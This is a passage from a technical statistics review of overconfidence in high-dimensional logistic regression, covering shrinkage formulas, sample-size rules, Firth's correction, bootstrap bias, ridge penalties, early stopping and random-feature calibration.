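For weak signals, γ²q′(γ) and LR/n both approach γ²/4, and the two formulas agree. For stronger signals, van Houwelingen and le Cessie's formula underestimates how far the slope falls below 1. At γ = 1 the shortfall is about 6.9κ, while their formula gives 5.3κ. At γ² = 5 the figures are 4.0κ and 1.9κ. These are first-order results, but the formula also underestimates the shortfall under the full theory. At κ = 0.1 and γ² = 5, it gives a slope of about 0.84, while the full theory gives 0.65.

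Pavlou and colleagues attribute the error to an assumption that all samples carry about the same amount of information. A sample's information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its fitted probability, so the amount varies widely when many probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

Pate, Martin and Riley (2026), in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*, tested the formula in about 14,000 simulated scenarios with up to 30 measured predictors. They grouped the scenarios by C-statistic, the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it. The formula's value was too high by 0.097 on average for C-statistics between 0.80 and 0.85, and too low by 0.144 for those between 0.60 and 0.65. The errors changed sign at a C-statistic of around 0.73.

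The proportional theory doesn't explain the errors at low C-statistics, since it assumes many features. With few features, chance variation in the length of the fitted coefficient vector raises the average calibration slope. In linear regression with independent features of equal variance, this effect replaces d by d − 2 in the formula for the slope's shortfall below 1, which matters a lot with three predictors but very little with 300.

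### Ten events per variable

The best-known rule for avoiding overfitting is to have at least ten events per candidate predictor, where events are patients with the outcome. With balanced labels, this means 20 samples per feature, or κ = 0.05. At that ratio, a 90% prediction is still about 7 percentage points too high when γ = 1. Sur and Candès reject the rule for models with many features. Martin, Riley and colleagues call it too simplistic and weakly supported in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* (2021).

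Riley and colleagues proposed a replacement in 2019. Their criteria require a shrinkage factor of at least 0.9, a small difference between the apparent and adjusted R² of the model, and a precise estimate of the intercept. The first criterion turns the shrinkage formula into a sample size:

n = d / ((S − 1) · log(1 − R²/S))

S is the target shrinkage factor and R² is the Cox–Snell R², which equals 1 − e^(−LR/n). Researchers have to guess R² in advance, usually from earlier models of the same outcome.

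Because the formula relies on van Houwelingen and le Cessie's approximation, it asks for too few patients when the predictors are strong. Pavlou and colleagues report that the sample may have to be 20% larger at a C-statistic of 0.80, 50% larger at 0.85 and twice as large at 0.90. They recommend simulating datasets of different sizes until the typical slope reaches the target. Pate and colleagues compared the two methods for a model of pre-eclampsia, which affects about 5% of the pregnancies in their example:

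| Predictors | C-statistic | Sample size by formula | Sample size by simulation | Events per predictor (simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 3,236 | 2,280 | 23 |
| 13 | 0.71 | 4,114 | 3,820 | 15 |
| 23 | 0.85 | 2,157 | 2,985 | 6.5 |

The last column shows that a model with weak predictors needs more than three times as many events per predictor as one with strong predictors to reach the same slope, so no fixed number can work.

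Many studies don't meet even the old rule of ten events per predictor. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* reviewed 119 studies published in July 2020. About 75% fell below that threshold, and only nine gave any justification for their sample size.

### The bias of the MLE and Firth's correction

The claim that coefficients are too large has a basis in classical theory. Suppose 80% of patients have an outcome, so the true log-odds are 1.39, and we estimate the log-odds from ten patients. If nine have the outcome, the estimate is 2.20, which is 0.81 too high. If seven do, the estimate is 0.85, which is 0.54 too low. An error of a given size in the frequency produces a larger error in the log-odds when it moves the estimate away from zero.

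With a fixed number of features d, this bias is of order 1/n, so it becomes negligible next to the random error as the number of samples n grows. But it increases with d. For γ = 1 the inflation factor is about 1 + 1.05d/n, so with 1,000 samples the coefficients are about 1% too large with ten features and 11% too large with 100. Sur and Candès note that earlier work on corrections treated the bias as a small-sample effect, whereas it persists however large the sample is if d grows in proportion to n.

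The standard correction is due to David Firth, who proposed in 1993 to maximise

log-likelihood + ½ log det(XᵀDX)

X is the matrix of features, including a column of ones for the intercept, and D is a diagonal matrix with entries p(1 − p), where p is the fitted probability for each sample. The added term is the logarithm of the Jeffreys prior, a standard prior in Bayesian statistics. It penalises probabilities close to 0 or 1. With a fixed number of features, the term reduces the bias from order 1/n to order 1/n².

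The penalty also keeps the coefficients finite when the MLE doesn't exist, provided that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. In the earlier example, five patients have a rare symptom, and all of them are ill. In a model with only this symptom and an intercept, the penalty amounts to adding half an ill patient and half a healthy one to each group, those with the symptom and those without. The predicted risk for patients with the symptom is then 5.5/6, or 92%, instead of 100%.

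Firth's theory does not cover the proportional regime, so Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2024), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, studied that regime by simulation. For each of 100 combinations of κ, signal strength and intercept, they generated 100 datasets of 2,000 samples. They then regressed the fitted coefficients on the true ones, where a slope of 1 means no inflation. In the 22 combinations where the MLE exists in the limit, the slopes averaged 1.016, with a standard deviation of 0.031.

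Where the MLE does not exist, the penalty usually shrinks the coefficients too much. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz conjecture that the inflation factor there follows a power law, as long as the intercept isn't too large compared with the signal. Without an intercept, their fitted exponents give

inflation factor ≈ κ^(−1.17) · γ^(−1.05)

For κ = 0.5 and γ = 5, the factor is about 0.41, so the coefficients are on average less than half their true size. Dividing them by the factor would remove this aggregate bias. The simulations strongly support the conjecture, but it has not been proved.

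### How much of the overconfidence is due to bias

As the expansion for small κ showed, an estimator without inflation would still be overconfident. The same is true at larger ratios. Suppose the fitted weights are the true weights plus noise perpendicular to them, with no inflation. Then w⋆ is one leg of a right triangle whose hypotenuse is the fitted vector, so R = γ/cos θ. The multiplier γ cos θ/R, which converts fitted scores into average true scores, is therefore

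cos² θ

This is below 1 whenever the fitted direction is wrong, and hidden variation makes the overconfidence worse. So Firth's correction can't calibrate the probabilities in the region where it removes the inflation.

For small κ the contribution of the bias has a simple formula. Its share of the shortfall in the calibration slope is

**½ · (1 − E[Z²σ′(γZ)] / E[σ′(γZ)])**

The share of the shortfall is 15% at γ = 1, about the same as inflation's share of the calibration gap in the earlier worked example, and 32% at γ² = 5. It can't reach one half however strong the signal is, because both expectations are positive.

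Bias matters somewhat more at larger ratios. In the earlier example with κ = 0.2 and γ² = 5, dividing the weights by the inflation factor raised the true frequency of events predicted at 90% from 69.4% to 77.6%. Removing the bias closes only 8.2 percentage points of the 20.6-point gap and raises the calibration slope from 0.38 to only 0.57.

A medical statistician could fairly reply that overfitting includes noise in the coefficients as well as bias. In linear regression, least squares gives unbiased coefficients, but its predictions are still too spread out and benefit from shrinkage. A shrinkage factor based on the calibration slope corrects for both bias and noise, so it can work when dividing by the inflation factor does not. The medical remedy is therefore better than the explanation often given for it, that the coefficients are too large on average.

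### Estimating the shrinkage factor in small samples

The remedy works only if the estimated shrinkage factor is close to the right one. The main alternative to the formula is the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by resampling the training data. Statisticians draw n patients with replacement, refit the model, and compute its calibration slope on the original data. They repeat this a few hundred times and use the average slope as the shrinkage factor.

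In Pate and colleagues' simulations, the median size of the bias was 0.007 for the bootstrap and 0.032 for the formula. But they also sampled small datasets from the records of 20,413 intensive-care patients to predict acute kidney injury, and there the bootstrap's advantage was less clear. Here are the average shrinkage factors with ten predictors:

| Patients | Factor needed in the full dataset | Bootstrap | Formula |
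|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 250 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

With 100 patients, the bootstrap shrinks the coefficients far too little on average. The error can be much larger in individual datasets, where the two estimates sometimes differed by more than 1.

More awkwardly, the estimated and required factors tend to move in opposite directions. Van Houwelingen noticed this in 2001, and Van Calster and colleagues confirmed it in 2020 for a range of shrinkage methods. It probably happens because some training samples, by chance, make the outcome look unusually predictable. The fitted weights are then especially large and need more shrinkage. But LR is also large in such a sample, so the formula gives a factor close to 1, which shrinks the weights very little.

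Larger samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. Martin and colleagues simulated models with ten predictors at the sample sizes Riley and colleagues recommend. The average slope was close to 1 for every method, and closer with penalisation than without, but penalised models varied more from one dataset to the next. Pavlou and colleagues found that the recommended sizes are riskiest for small models. At a C-statistic of 0.7 with 10% of patients having the outcome, they chose the sample size so that the median slope was 0.9. The slope was between 0.85 and 1.15 in 73% of datasets with 12 predictors, but in 54% with four. Reaching 80% with four predictors took 2.7 times as many patients.

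Bootstrap shrinkage helped only a little in the smaller models. With six predictors, it raised the share of datasets with an acceptable slope from 60% to 65%. Some of the instability may be unavoidable. In simulations of ridge regression, which penalises large weights, *To tune or not to tune* (2021) found that even the best penalty, chosen with knowledge of the true probabilities, varied substantially between datasets.

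### Why the bootstrap fails at a fixed ratio

Park and Lee proved that some of the bootstrap's small-sample error remains in the proportional regime, where the number of features grows in proportion to the number of samples. Even unlimited resamples don't remove it.

A resample of n patients contains some patients several times and leaves others out. On average it includes a fraction 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the original patients. The ratio of features to distinct patients therefore rises from κ to

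κ / (1 − 1/e) ≈ 1.58κ

With a fixed number of features, both ratios go to zero, so the difference between them doesn't matter. In the proportional regime, the refitted models converge to a different limit from the original model. The refit also gives extra weight to repeated patients. The original data are a poor substitute for new patients, since the refit has already used 63% of the original patients.

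These distortions don't cancel. Park and Lee studied the usual bootstrap correction, which estimates how much better a model performs on its training data than on new data and subtracts the difference. For γ = 0.3 and κ = 0.1, the models had an average C-statistic of 0.534 on new data, but the corrected estimate was 0.046 too high. Doubling both the samples and the features left the error at 0.046. When the features have almost no relation to the outcome and κ is small, the bootstrap estimate of the calibration slope is close to one half, while the true slope is close to zero, so shrinking the coefficients by that estimate leaves the model overconfident.

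One common method for computing bootstrap confidence intervals takes the range of apparent performance across resamples and shifts it by the estimated correction. As n grows, the interval narrows around the wrong value, so the probability that it contains the true performance goes to zero. Park and Lee tested nominal 95% intervals for the Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes) at κ = 0.1. For γ = 1, the intervals contained the true value in 15% of datasets with 600 samples and 3% of those with 1,200. For γ = 0.3, coverage fell from 8% to zero.

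Bootstrap refits can also fail because the maximum likelihood estimate may not exist for the resampled data. Resampling lowers the separability threshold by the same factor of 0.63, so for γ² = 5 the threshold falls from κ = 0.326 to 0.206. In a test with 170 hospital patients and 34 predictors, 49% of the bootstrap refits failed.

Park and Lee's alternative needs only the original fit. It reverses the calculation from the leave-one-out argument, in which including a sample moves its score from S to t = S + λ⋆(y − σ(t)). The steps are:

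1. Fit the model by maximum likelihood and compute each training score t.
2. Find the λ for which the average of λσ′(t)/(1 + λσ′(t)) equals d/n. This average is the mean leverage, so the calculation doesn't require the true weights or the feature covariance.
3. Replace each training score by t − λ(y − σ(t)), which approximates the score the sample would have had if the model had never seen it.
4. Compute the calibration slope, C-statistic or loss from these adjusted scores and the labels.

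The adjustment makes the model's errors on training samples as large as they would be on new data. When κ = 0.1 and γ² = 5, λ is 0.96, and a training sample with a fitted probability of 90% gets an adjusted probability of 89% if its label is 1 and 96% if its label is 0.

For Gaussian features, Park and Lee proved that these estimates converge to the model's true performance wherever the MLE exists. In simulations, including some at κ = 0.351, their 95% intervals for the Brier score and the log loss had coverage between 93.0% and 96.6%. The intervals have to account for the error that all the adjusted scores share through the fit and λ, because leaving it out reduced coverage to as low as 75%.

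The estimated calibration slope could also serve as a shrinkage factor, without needing resampling or held-out patients. However, the method requires λ to be nearly the same for every sample. Park and Lee extend the theory to some non-Gaussian features, but show that it gives biased estimates for certain mixtures of Gaussians in which the overall size of the feature vector varies between samples.

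## The view that fitting without a penalty or early stopping is to blame

With few samples per feature, every method gets the direction of the weights wrong. According to the fourth explanation, this error doesn't have to cause overconfidence. A method that accounted for uncertainty in the weights would give them close to the length that makes predictions calibrated, given the angle between the estimated and true weights. Maximum likelihood instead picks the best-fitting weights and predicts as if they were exact. On this view, a high ratio κ only makes the data less informative, and the overconfidence comes from a fitting method that doesn't account for this.

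### The Bayes-optimal predictor

The Bayes-optimal predictor from the first section is the best evidence for this view. It uses the same training data as maximum likelihood but averages over all plausible weight vectors, and it has no calibration gap.

This works because, if w⋆ really comes from the distribution that the predictor assumes, the predictor's output is the probability of label 1 given the training data and the new input. By the definition of conditional probability, 90% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 90% then have label 1. This is an average over many training sets, so the predictor could still be overconfident on some and underconfident on others. But Clarté and colleagues showed that for Gaussian features and probit labels, the gap is zero on almost every training set in the proportional limit.

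Averaging matters because the plausible weight vectors give different probabilities for a new input. In the paper's setting with γ = 1, a noise level of τ = 0.5 and ten samples per feature, an input one standard deviation from the decision boundary gets a probability of 97.2% if we average the weight vectors first and treat the result as exact. Averaging the vectors' probabilities instead gives 95.1%, which is the true frequency of label 1 among such inputs. With five samples per feature, the probabilities vary more from one plausible vector to another, and the Bayes-optimal probability falls to 91.8%.

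For this data model, an approximate message passing algorithm can efficiently average over all weight vectors, even in a thousand dimensions. Clarté and colleagues proved that its probabilities match the Bayes-optimal ones for almost every new input as the number of features grows.

With ten samples per feature, a predictor that knows w⋆ misclassifies 14.8% of new inputs. The error rate is 2.5 percentage points higher for the Bayes-optimal predictor and 2.6 points higher for unpenalised logistic regression. Limited data therefore reduce even the best method's accuracy, but they don't have to make it overconfident.

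### How a penalty changes the length and direction

Few people use the Bayes-optimal predictor. The common way to restrain a fit is a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared length of the weights to the average training loss:

average logistic loss + (μ/2)·‖w‖²

μ denotes the penalty strength here, instead of the usual λ, because λ⋆ already has another meaning. The minimum exists for any positive μ, even when the training data are separable.

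Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi (2019), in *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, derived the proportional limit of this fit for Gaussian features. Each coefficient again behaves as α⋆ times the true one plus Gaussian noise, and only two of Sur and Candès's three equations change. With the same symbols as before (T is the true score, t the training score and r the residual), they become

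σ⋆² = (λ⋆/κ)² · E[r²]

μα⋆γ² = E[T · r]

1 − κ + μλ⋆ = E[1 / (1 + λ⋆ σ′(t))]

The second equation implies that the residuals stay positively correlated with the true scores, because the penalised fit leaves some of the signal unfitted, which lowers α⋆. The third implies that a sample's label determines on average a fraction κ − μλ⋆ of its own fitted score, instead of κ, so the fit absorbs less of the samples' noise. In simulations with 250 features and γ = 1, Salehi and colleagues found that both the inflation factor and the noise fell as the penalty grew, as the equations predict. *RAPTOR* (2026) describes the same limit geometrically, using the components of the fitted vector parallel and perpendicular to w⋆.

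The formulas for R and θ carry over unchanged, and so does the calibration gap. Solving the equations numerically for the earlier example, with κ = 0.2 and γ² = 5, gives approximately:

| Penalty μ | Fitted length R | Angle θ | Calibrating length at that angle | True frequency when the prediction is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.97 | 32.3° | 1.51 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 2.60 | 31.2° | 1.55 | 78% |
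| 0.04 | 1.72 | 30.5° | 1.57 | 88% |
| 0.16 | 0.95 | 31.0° | 1.55 | 98% |

The penalty changes the length of the fitted coefficient vector by a factor of four and its angle by less than two degrees. The length needed for calibration hardly changes, so as the penalty increases, the fit goes from overconfident to underconfident and is calibrated at a penalty of about 0.05. Clarté and colleagues found the same change for probit labels at three noise levels. They also found that the penalty that removes the calibration gap depends only mildly on the probability level, as we would expect if one length is nearly right for all levels.

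If μ keeps growing, all predictions approach 50%. The calibration gap at a fixed level p, such as 90%, then tends to p − 1, because the few inputs that still get that prediction are so far from the boundary that their labels are almost certain. On separable data, the gap tends to the opposite extreme, p − ½.

The direction also has a simple limit under a strong penalty. The weights then point along the sum of the training inputs, with a plus sign for label 1 and a minus sign for label 0, and

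cos θ = q(γ) / √(q(γ)² + κ/4)

where q(γ) = E[Zσ(γZ)] as before. At κ = 0.2 this gives an angle of 35 degrees, slightly worse than the MLE. With as many features as samples it gives 58 degrees, compared with 61 for the maximum-margin direction that an unrestrained fit approaches. When data are that scarce, simply adding up the signed inputs gives a better direction than training to the end.

### The penalty that matches the true weights

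Ridge regression has a Bayesian interpretation. If the true weights come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and total variance γ², the single most plausible weight vector is the ridge fit with

**μ = κ / γ²**

The penalty should be stronger when there are more features per sample and weaker when the signal is stronger. For κ = 0.2 and γ² = 5, μ is 0.04, as in the third row of the table.

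We can see why this is roughly the right amount from the average product of score and residual. The average is zero when no rescaling of the scores would lower the loss, negative when the scores are too spread out and positive when they are too close together. On the training data, the penalised fit has an average of μR², so it looks underconfident there. On new data the average is lower by about κ when κ is small, because each training sample has pulled its own score towards its label. What remains is approximately

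μγ² − κ

which is zero at μ = κ/γ². To be calibrated on new data, a fit has to look underconfident on its training data.

For larger κ the match is no longer exact, and the fit with μ = κ/γ² is still somewhat overconfident. Its 90% predictions come true 88% of the time. Clarté and colleagues found the same with logistic labels and γ = 1. Over the range of ratios they plotted, this fit was overconfident at the 75% level and had a higher calibration error than fits with penalties tuned for accuracy or log loss. Both tuned penalties were stronger than κ/γ².

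Even a penalty that matches the true distribution of the weights doesn't fully remove overconfidence. Fitting with it gives the single most probable weight vector, and predicting from that vector alone ignores other plausible vectors that would give different predictions. A slightly stronger penalty can compensate by shrinking the weights further, but the Bayes-optimal predictor needs no such adjustment because it averages over the plausible vectors.

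### Tuning for accuracy or for loss

People usually choose the penalty by comparing several values on validation data. They can compare error rates or log losses, and which measure they use matters for calibration. Bai and colleagues remark that a ridge penalty generally reduces the calibration error as long as it shortens the weights without turning them too far from w⋆, but that the best penalty for accuracy may not be the best for calibration.

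The error rate depends only on the angle, which is nearly the same in the last three rows of the table, so their error rates differ by less than one percentage point. Choosing by error rate on a validation set of ordinary size could easily select any of these three penalties, yet their 90% predictions come true between 78% and 98% of the time. The log loss can distinguish between the penalties because it also depends on the length of the weights.

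Clarté and colleagues compared the two criteria over a range of ratios and noise levels. At τ = 0.5, the fits selected by the two criteria differed in error rate by only about 0.0001. Tuning for loss led to a stronger penalty and, for most settings, to much less overconfidence. It led to mild underconfidence when there were few samples per feature. The loss-tuned fit was the more overconfident of the two when there was more data and the labels were noisier.

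They also point out a drawback of the loss-tuned fit, which is that the Bayes-optimal probabilities varied more among inputs with the same fitted probability than they did for the accuracy-tuned fit. The loss-tuned fit's probabilities were better on average, but not necessarily for each input.

The log loss is the sum of miscalibration and a remainder that no adjustment of the predictions can remove, so choosing the penalty that minimises it is a compromise. Berta and colleagues analysed ridge-penalised logistic regression on data with a separate Gaussian distribution for each class, and showed that the two parts are usually smallest at different penalties. In one example, where the best possible classifier has an error rate of 10% and there are half as many features as samples, the penalty with the lowest total loss lies between the two optima. Choosing the penalty that minimises the remainder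 and then removing the miscalibration would lower the loss by 2%. In other settings, the reduction reached 25%.

When most features are about equally informative, calibration almost always needs a stronger penalty than separating the classes does. The reverse is true when most features are poor and a few are very good. Tuning the penalty for accuracy may therefore leave the model either overconfident or underconfident.

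### Stopping gradient descent early

Early stopping restrains the fit without a penalty. Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero, so every prediction is 50%, and the weights grow as training proceeds. The first step is along the sum of the inputs, each signed by its label, which is also the direction of the weights fitted under a very strong penalty. Stopping early leaves the weight vector shorter than it would eventually become.

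Wu and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a suitable stopping time approaches the log loss of w⋆ as the number of samples grows and the problem stays the same. This holds for every well-specified logistic regression with Gaussian features, provided that the features have finite total variance and the signal strength γ is finite. There may be more features than samples, or even infinitely many. The probability error is at most half of the excess loss, so it also goes to zero. This is stronger than good calibration, because the predictions approach the true probability for each input.

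The proof uses a property of gradient descent with small enough steps. For any reference weight vector u, as long as the training loss of the current weights is at least that of u, their distance from u is at most the length of u, so they are at most twice as long as u. Stopping when the training loss first falls to that of u therefore gives weights that fit the training data as well as u does and are not much longer.

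Their first bound uses a simplified version of w⋆ as the reference. It keeps the k components that contribute most to the variance of the true score and sets the others to zero. If V is the total variance of the features and w⋆ₖ is the simplified vector, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess loss ≤ C · √( max(1, V‖w⋆ₖ‖²) · log²(n/δ) / n ) + variance of the omitted part of the true score

Here C is a constant. A larger k leaves out less of the signal but makes the reference longer and the first term larger. If k grows slowly enough with n, both terms go to zero.

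The second bound applies when w⋆ itself has finite length. The reference is then w⋆, so training stops when its loss falls to the training loss of the true weights. With sᵢ for the variances of the features in decreasing order, and under mild conditions on their scale, the bound for any k is

excess loss ≤ C · ‖w⋆‖ · ( k/n + √((sₖ₊₁ + sₖ₊₂ + …)/n) + √V · log(n‖w⋆‖V/δ)/n )

This allows faster rates. For example, if feature i has variance i⁻² and contributes i⁻⁴ to the variance of the true score, the first bound shrinks like n^(−1/2) and the second like n^(−2/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

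To illustrate the theory, Wu and colleagues ran gradient descent with 2,000 features and 1,000 samples. Feature i had variance i⁻², the first 100 true weights were 1, and the rest were 0. The excess loss and excess error rate were both small when training stopped at a suitable time, but grew once the model classified all training samples correctly.

The bounds don't explain how well early stopping did in this simulation. Even with C = 1, the first bound is at least 0.76 for 1,000 samples, whatever k is. Predicting 50% for every input has an excess loss below 0.69, so at this sample size the bound guarantees less than we could get without training.

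The word "every" also needs qualifying. If all features have the same variance and w⋆ has a fixed length, the two bounds are of order √(d/n) and d/n, up to logarithmic factors, so they do not go to zero when d grows in proportion to n. No method could drive the errors to zero in that regime, since even the Bayes-optimal predictor has the wrong direction. Early stopping makes the probability error vanish when the problem is fixed and a growing sample reveals more of it, for example when a few high-variance directions carry most of the signal.

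Training without early stopping can also harm accuracy. Wu and colleagues describe a class of problems in which w⋆ uses only a few features, but the number of features exceeds the number of samples by a logarithmic factor. Every weight vector that classifies the whole training set correctly then has an excess error rate of at least order 1/√(log n). Halving this bound requires raising the sample size to roughly the fourth power, whereas early stopping needs only polynomially many samples to reach a given accuracy.

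### Are early stopping and a penalty the same thing?

People often treat early stopping as a form of ridge penalty, with longer training corresponding to a weaker penalty. Wu and colleagues tested how closely the two match by comparing gradient descent after t steps of size η with the ridge fit at μ = 1/(ηt). For any smooth convex loss, the angle between the two weight vectors is at most 45 degrees, and the early-stopped vector is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the ridge vector.

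This is enough to transfer their bounds on the loss from one method to the other, up to a constant, but it's too loose to draw any conclusions about calibration from. In the table above, the fit at μ = 0.01 is only 2.7 times as long as the one at μ = 0.16, yet the first is clearly overconfident and the second underconfident.

For separable data, they also compared the two paths in the limit, as training time goes to infinity and the penalty goes to zero. Both weight vectors grow without bound in the maximum-margin direction. If the training samples that determine the margin span the same space as all the samples, each stopping time can be matched to a penalty so that the distance between the weight vectors goes to zero.

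Without that condition, the distance can go to infinity. The counterexample has two samples with the same label. The first lies on the horizontal axis and alone determines the margin, and the second lies directly above it. The two methods put increasingly different weights on the vertical feature, but the difference grows extremely slowly, as the logarithm of the logarithm of the length. These results concern fits that are already badly overconfident, so they don't help in choosing a stopping time.

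### A guarantee for smooth calibration error

The results so far rely on Gaussian features. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, proved a result that makes no assumption about how the data are distributed, using a different measure of calibration. The smooth calibration error is

max over h of E[h(p̂) · (y − p̂)]

where p̂ is the prediction and h is any function with values between −1 and 1 whose slope is never steeper than 1. If h could be any function with values in that range, the maximum would be the ordinary calibration error. Limiting the slope means that nearby predictions get similar weights, so the measure doesn't jump when predictions change slightly, and one can estimate it without bins.

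The smooth calibration error is also smaller than the calibration error. In the first section's table of 1,000 inputs, the calibration error is 0.08. The best choice of h is ½ − p̂, which gives a smooth calibration error of 0.028.

The main argument assumes a model class flexible enough that, for any function f in it, the class also contains every version of f with smoothly adjusted predictions. If such an adjustment could lower the training loss by more than it raised the penalty, the penalised fit would already include it. For squared loss and functions of norm at most 1, the smooth calibration error on the training data is therefore at most √μ when the optimisation is exact. The bound for new data adds a term that depends on the complexity of the class. A stronger penalty increases √μ but reduces the added term.

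Linear logistic regression with many features does not satisfy this assumption. A ridge fit can scale all its scores up or down, but it can't change the shape of the relation between scores and probabilities. Kernel methods build a nonlinear function from similarities to the training samples. The theorem applies directly to certain kernel methods with a single input. Fujisawa and Futami also proved a weaker bound for kernel methods with many inputs, as long as the kernel can approximate any continuous function.

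This weaker bound is not very informative at ordinary sample sizes. For squared loss and a standard Gaussian kernel, the bound that holds with 95% probability is about 0.82 with 10,000 samples, even at the best penalty, whereas predicting 50% for everyone has a smooth calibration error of at most 0.5. With a million samples, the bound falls to about 0.38.

In Fujisawa and Futami's experiments with kernel logistic regression on a single input variable, the smooth calibration error fell and then rose as the penalty increased, but at very strong penalties it fell again towards zero. At those penalties the model predicted the overall frequency of label 1 for every input, like the constant model in the first section.

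### How much one has to know

All of these methods use information that maximum likelihood does not. The Bayes-optimal predictor requires the distribution of the true weights and the noise level, and the penalty κ/γ² requires the signal strength. The stopping times in Wu and colleagues' theorems depend on the training loss of w⋆ or of part of it. Nobody knows that loss in practice, so Wu and colleagues describe their result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time.

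The only extra information needed to set a ridge penalty is the number γ. One can estimate γ from the training data, for example with Sur and Candès's ProbeFrontier method, or avoid needing it by choosing the penalty that gives the lowest loss on validation data. This weakens the objection that it is unfair to blame maximum likelihood for not using information that it isn't given.

Even a rough guess of γ can improve calibration. In the example with κ = 0.2, someone who believed γ was twice its true value would set μ to 0.01, and someone who believed it was half would set μ to 0.16. Their 90% predictions would come true 78% and 98% of the time, respectively. Both are badly calibrated, but less so than with no penalty, where the figure is 69%.

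## Whether extra parameters or extra input dimensions do the harm

Bai and colleagues proved that the calibration gap of an unpenalised fit grows in proportion to d/n, yet early stopping can give accurate probabilities with infinitely many features. To see how both can be true, we have to separate the number of input dimensions from the number of parameters. In plain logistic regression, d counts both, because each feature adds one more way in which samples can differ and one more weight to estimate. We therefore can't tell from the d/n law which of the two causes the overconfidence.

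The number of parameters in a model can differ from the number of input dimensions in the data. A hospital that records 200 measurements per patient could fit a model to only 20 of them, or it could compute 20,000 nonlinear combinations and fit a weight to each.

### Fewer weights than inputs

Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, studied logistic regression fitted to only some of the features. If the omitted features affect the labels, they act as extra label noise. The theory of the MLE then applies with a weaker signal, and with κ equal to the number of fitted features divided by n.

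If all features matter equally in the earlier example with 800 features, 4,000 samples and γ² = 5, fitting only 400 of them leaves out half of the variance of the true score. Averaging the logistic function over the omitted half gives nearly a logistic model, with a signal strength of about 1.12 instead of 2.24, and κ falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Events predicted at 90% then occur about 78% of the time, up from 69%.

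The inputs vary in as many ways as before, so the improvement comes from estimating fewer weights, but accuracy falls from about 73% to 66%.

### More weights than inputs

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, used a model in which the number of weights can also exceed the number of inputs. It replaces the d inputs with N random features:

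zⱼ = φ(fⱼ·x)

Each fⱼ is a fixed random direction, φ is an S-shaped curve (the error function), and logistic regression fits one weight to each zⱼ. This is a two-layer neural network in which training changes only the second layer. The ratio κ of fitted features to samples is now N/n, which can vary while d/n stays the same.

The main setting has two samples per input dimension (n = 2d) and a signal strength of 1. Gaussian noise in the true score makes the labels still harder to predict, so even a classifier with the true weights misclassifies 33.2% of new inputs.

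The random features aren't Gaussian, but in the proportional limit the fit behaves as if each of them were

a (fⱼ·x) + b · noise

where the noise is Gaussian and independent of the inputs. For the error function, a is about 0.65 and b about 0.20, so 91% of a feature's variance is just a linear copy of the inputs. With this equivalence, Clarté and colleagues could calculate the calibration gap in the limit. They checked the results in simulations with 200 inputs.

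With almost no penalty, the gap at the 75% level rises as features are added, peaks at 0.25 where the training data become separable, and then falls as more are added. This resembles double descent, in which a model's test error peaks near the separability threshold and then falls again as the model grows. Deng and colleagues had found double descent in the test error when they varied the number of fitted features.

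The peak comes long before the model is over-parameterised. The random features behave like Gaussian ones, so the earlier formula for the separability threshold applies. For a signal this weak, it puts the threshold between 0.44 and 0.50 fitted weights per sample.

On the rising side of the peak, the extra weights cause the harm, most clearly when there are many samples per input dimension. With ten samples per input dimension and γ = 1, a plain logistic regression on the inputs has κ = 0.1 and a gap of roughly 10 points at the 75% level. Replacing the inputs with about 4.4 times as many random features raises κ to the threshold and widens the gap to 25 points, although the underlying inputs and the number of samples haven't changed.

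The falling side needs a qualification. With no penalty at all, the weights would grow without bound at every ratio above the threshold, and the gap would stay at 0.25 however many features we added. It falls because the calculation includes a very small penalty, of 10⁻⁴. Extra features increase the margin m, the distance from the hyperplane to the closest training sample, and a fit with a larger margin needs shorter weights to classify the training data confidently. In the simple one-direction calculation from the section on separable data, adding a penalty μ makes the length settle where

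m e^(−mR) = μR

For μ = 10⁻⁴, this gives a length of about 34 when the margin is 0.1 and about 7 when it is 1. So over-parameterisation can improve calibration at a fixed number of samples, as Clarté and colleagues say, but only if something limits the weights.

### Tuned penalties and Bayesian averaging

A penalty of 10⁻⁴ is far too weak for these data, so they also tried penalties tuned for accuracy and for log loss. In addition, they tested empirical Bayes, which treats the penalty as a Gaussian prior on the weights and averages the predictions of all weight vectors, weighted by how plausible each is. It can choose the penalty without validation data, by maximising the evidence, the probability that the model gives to the training labels before fitting any particular weights. Here is how the gap at the 75% level changed as they added features, again with two samples per input:

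| Method | Calibration |
|---|---|
| Almost no penalty | Overconfident, with a peak of 0.25 at the threshold |
| Ridge, tuned for accuracy | Overconfident throughout, still with a peak |
| Ridge, tuned for log loss | Slightly overconfident, then underconfident |
| Empirical Bayes, tuned for accuracy | Overconfident throughout |
| Empirical Bayes, tuned by evidence | Close to zero throughout |

The pattern was the same at the 60%, 90% and 95% levels.

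A penalty tuned for accuracy removes the peak in the test error, which then falls steadily as features are added. Surprisingly, the same penalty can leave a peak in the calibration gap, although the tuned fits showed no such peak with ten samples per input and no extra label noise.

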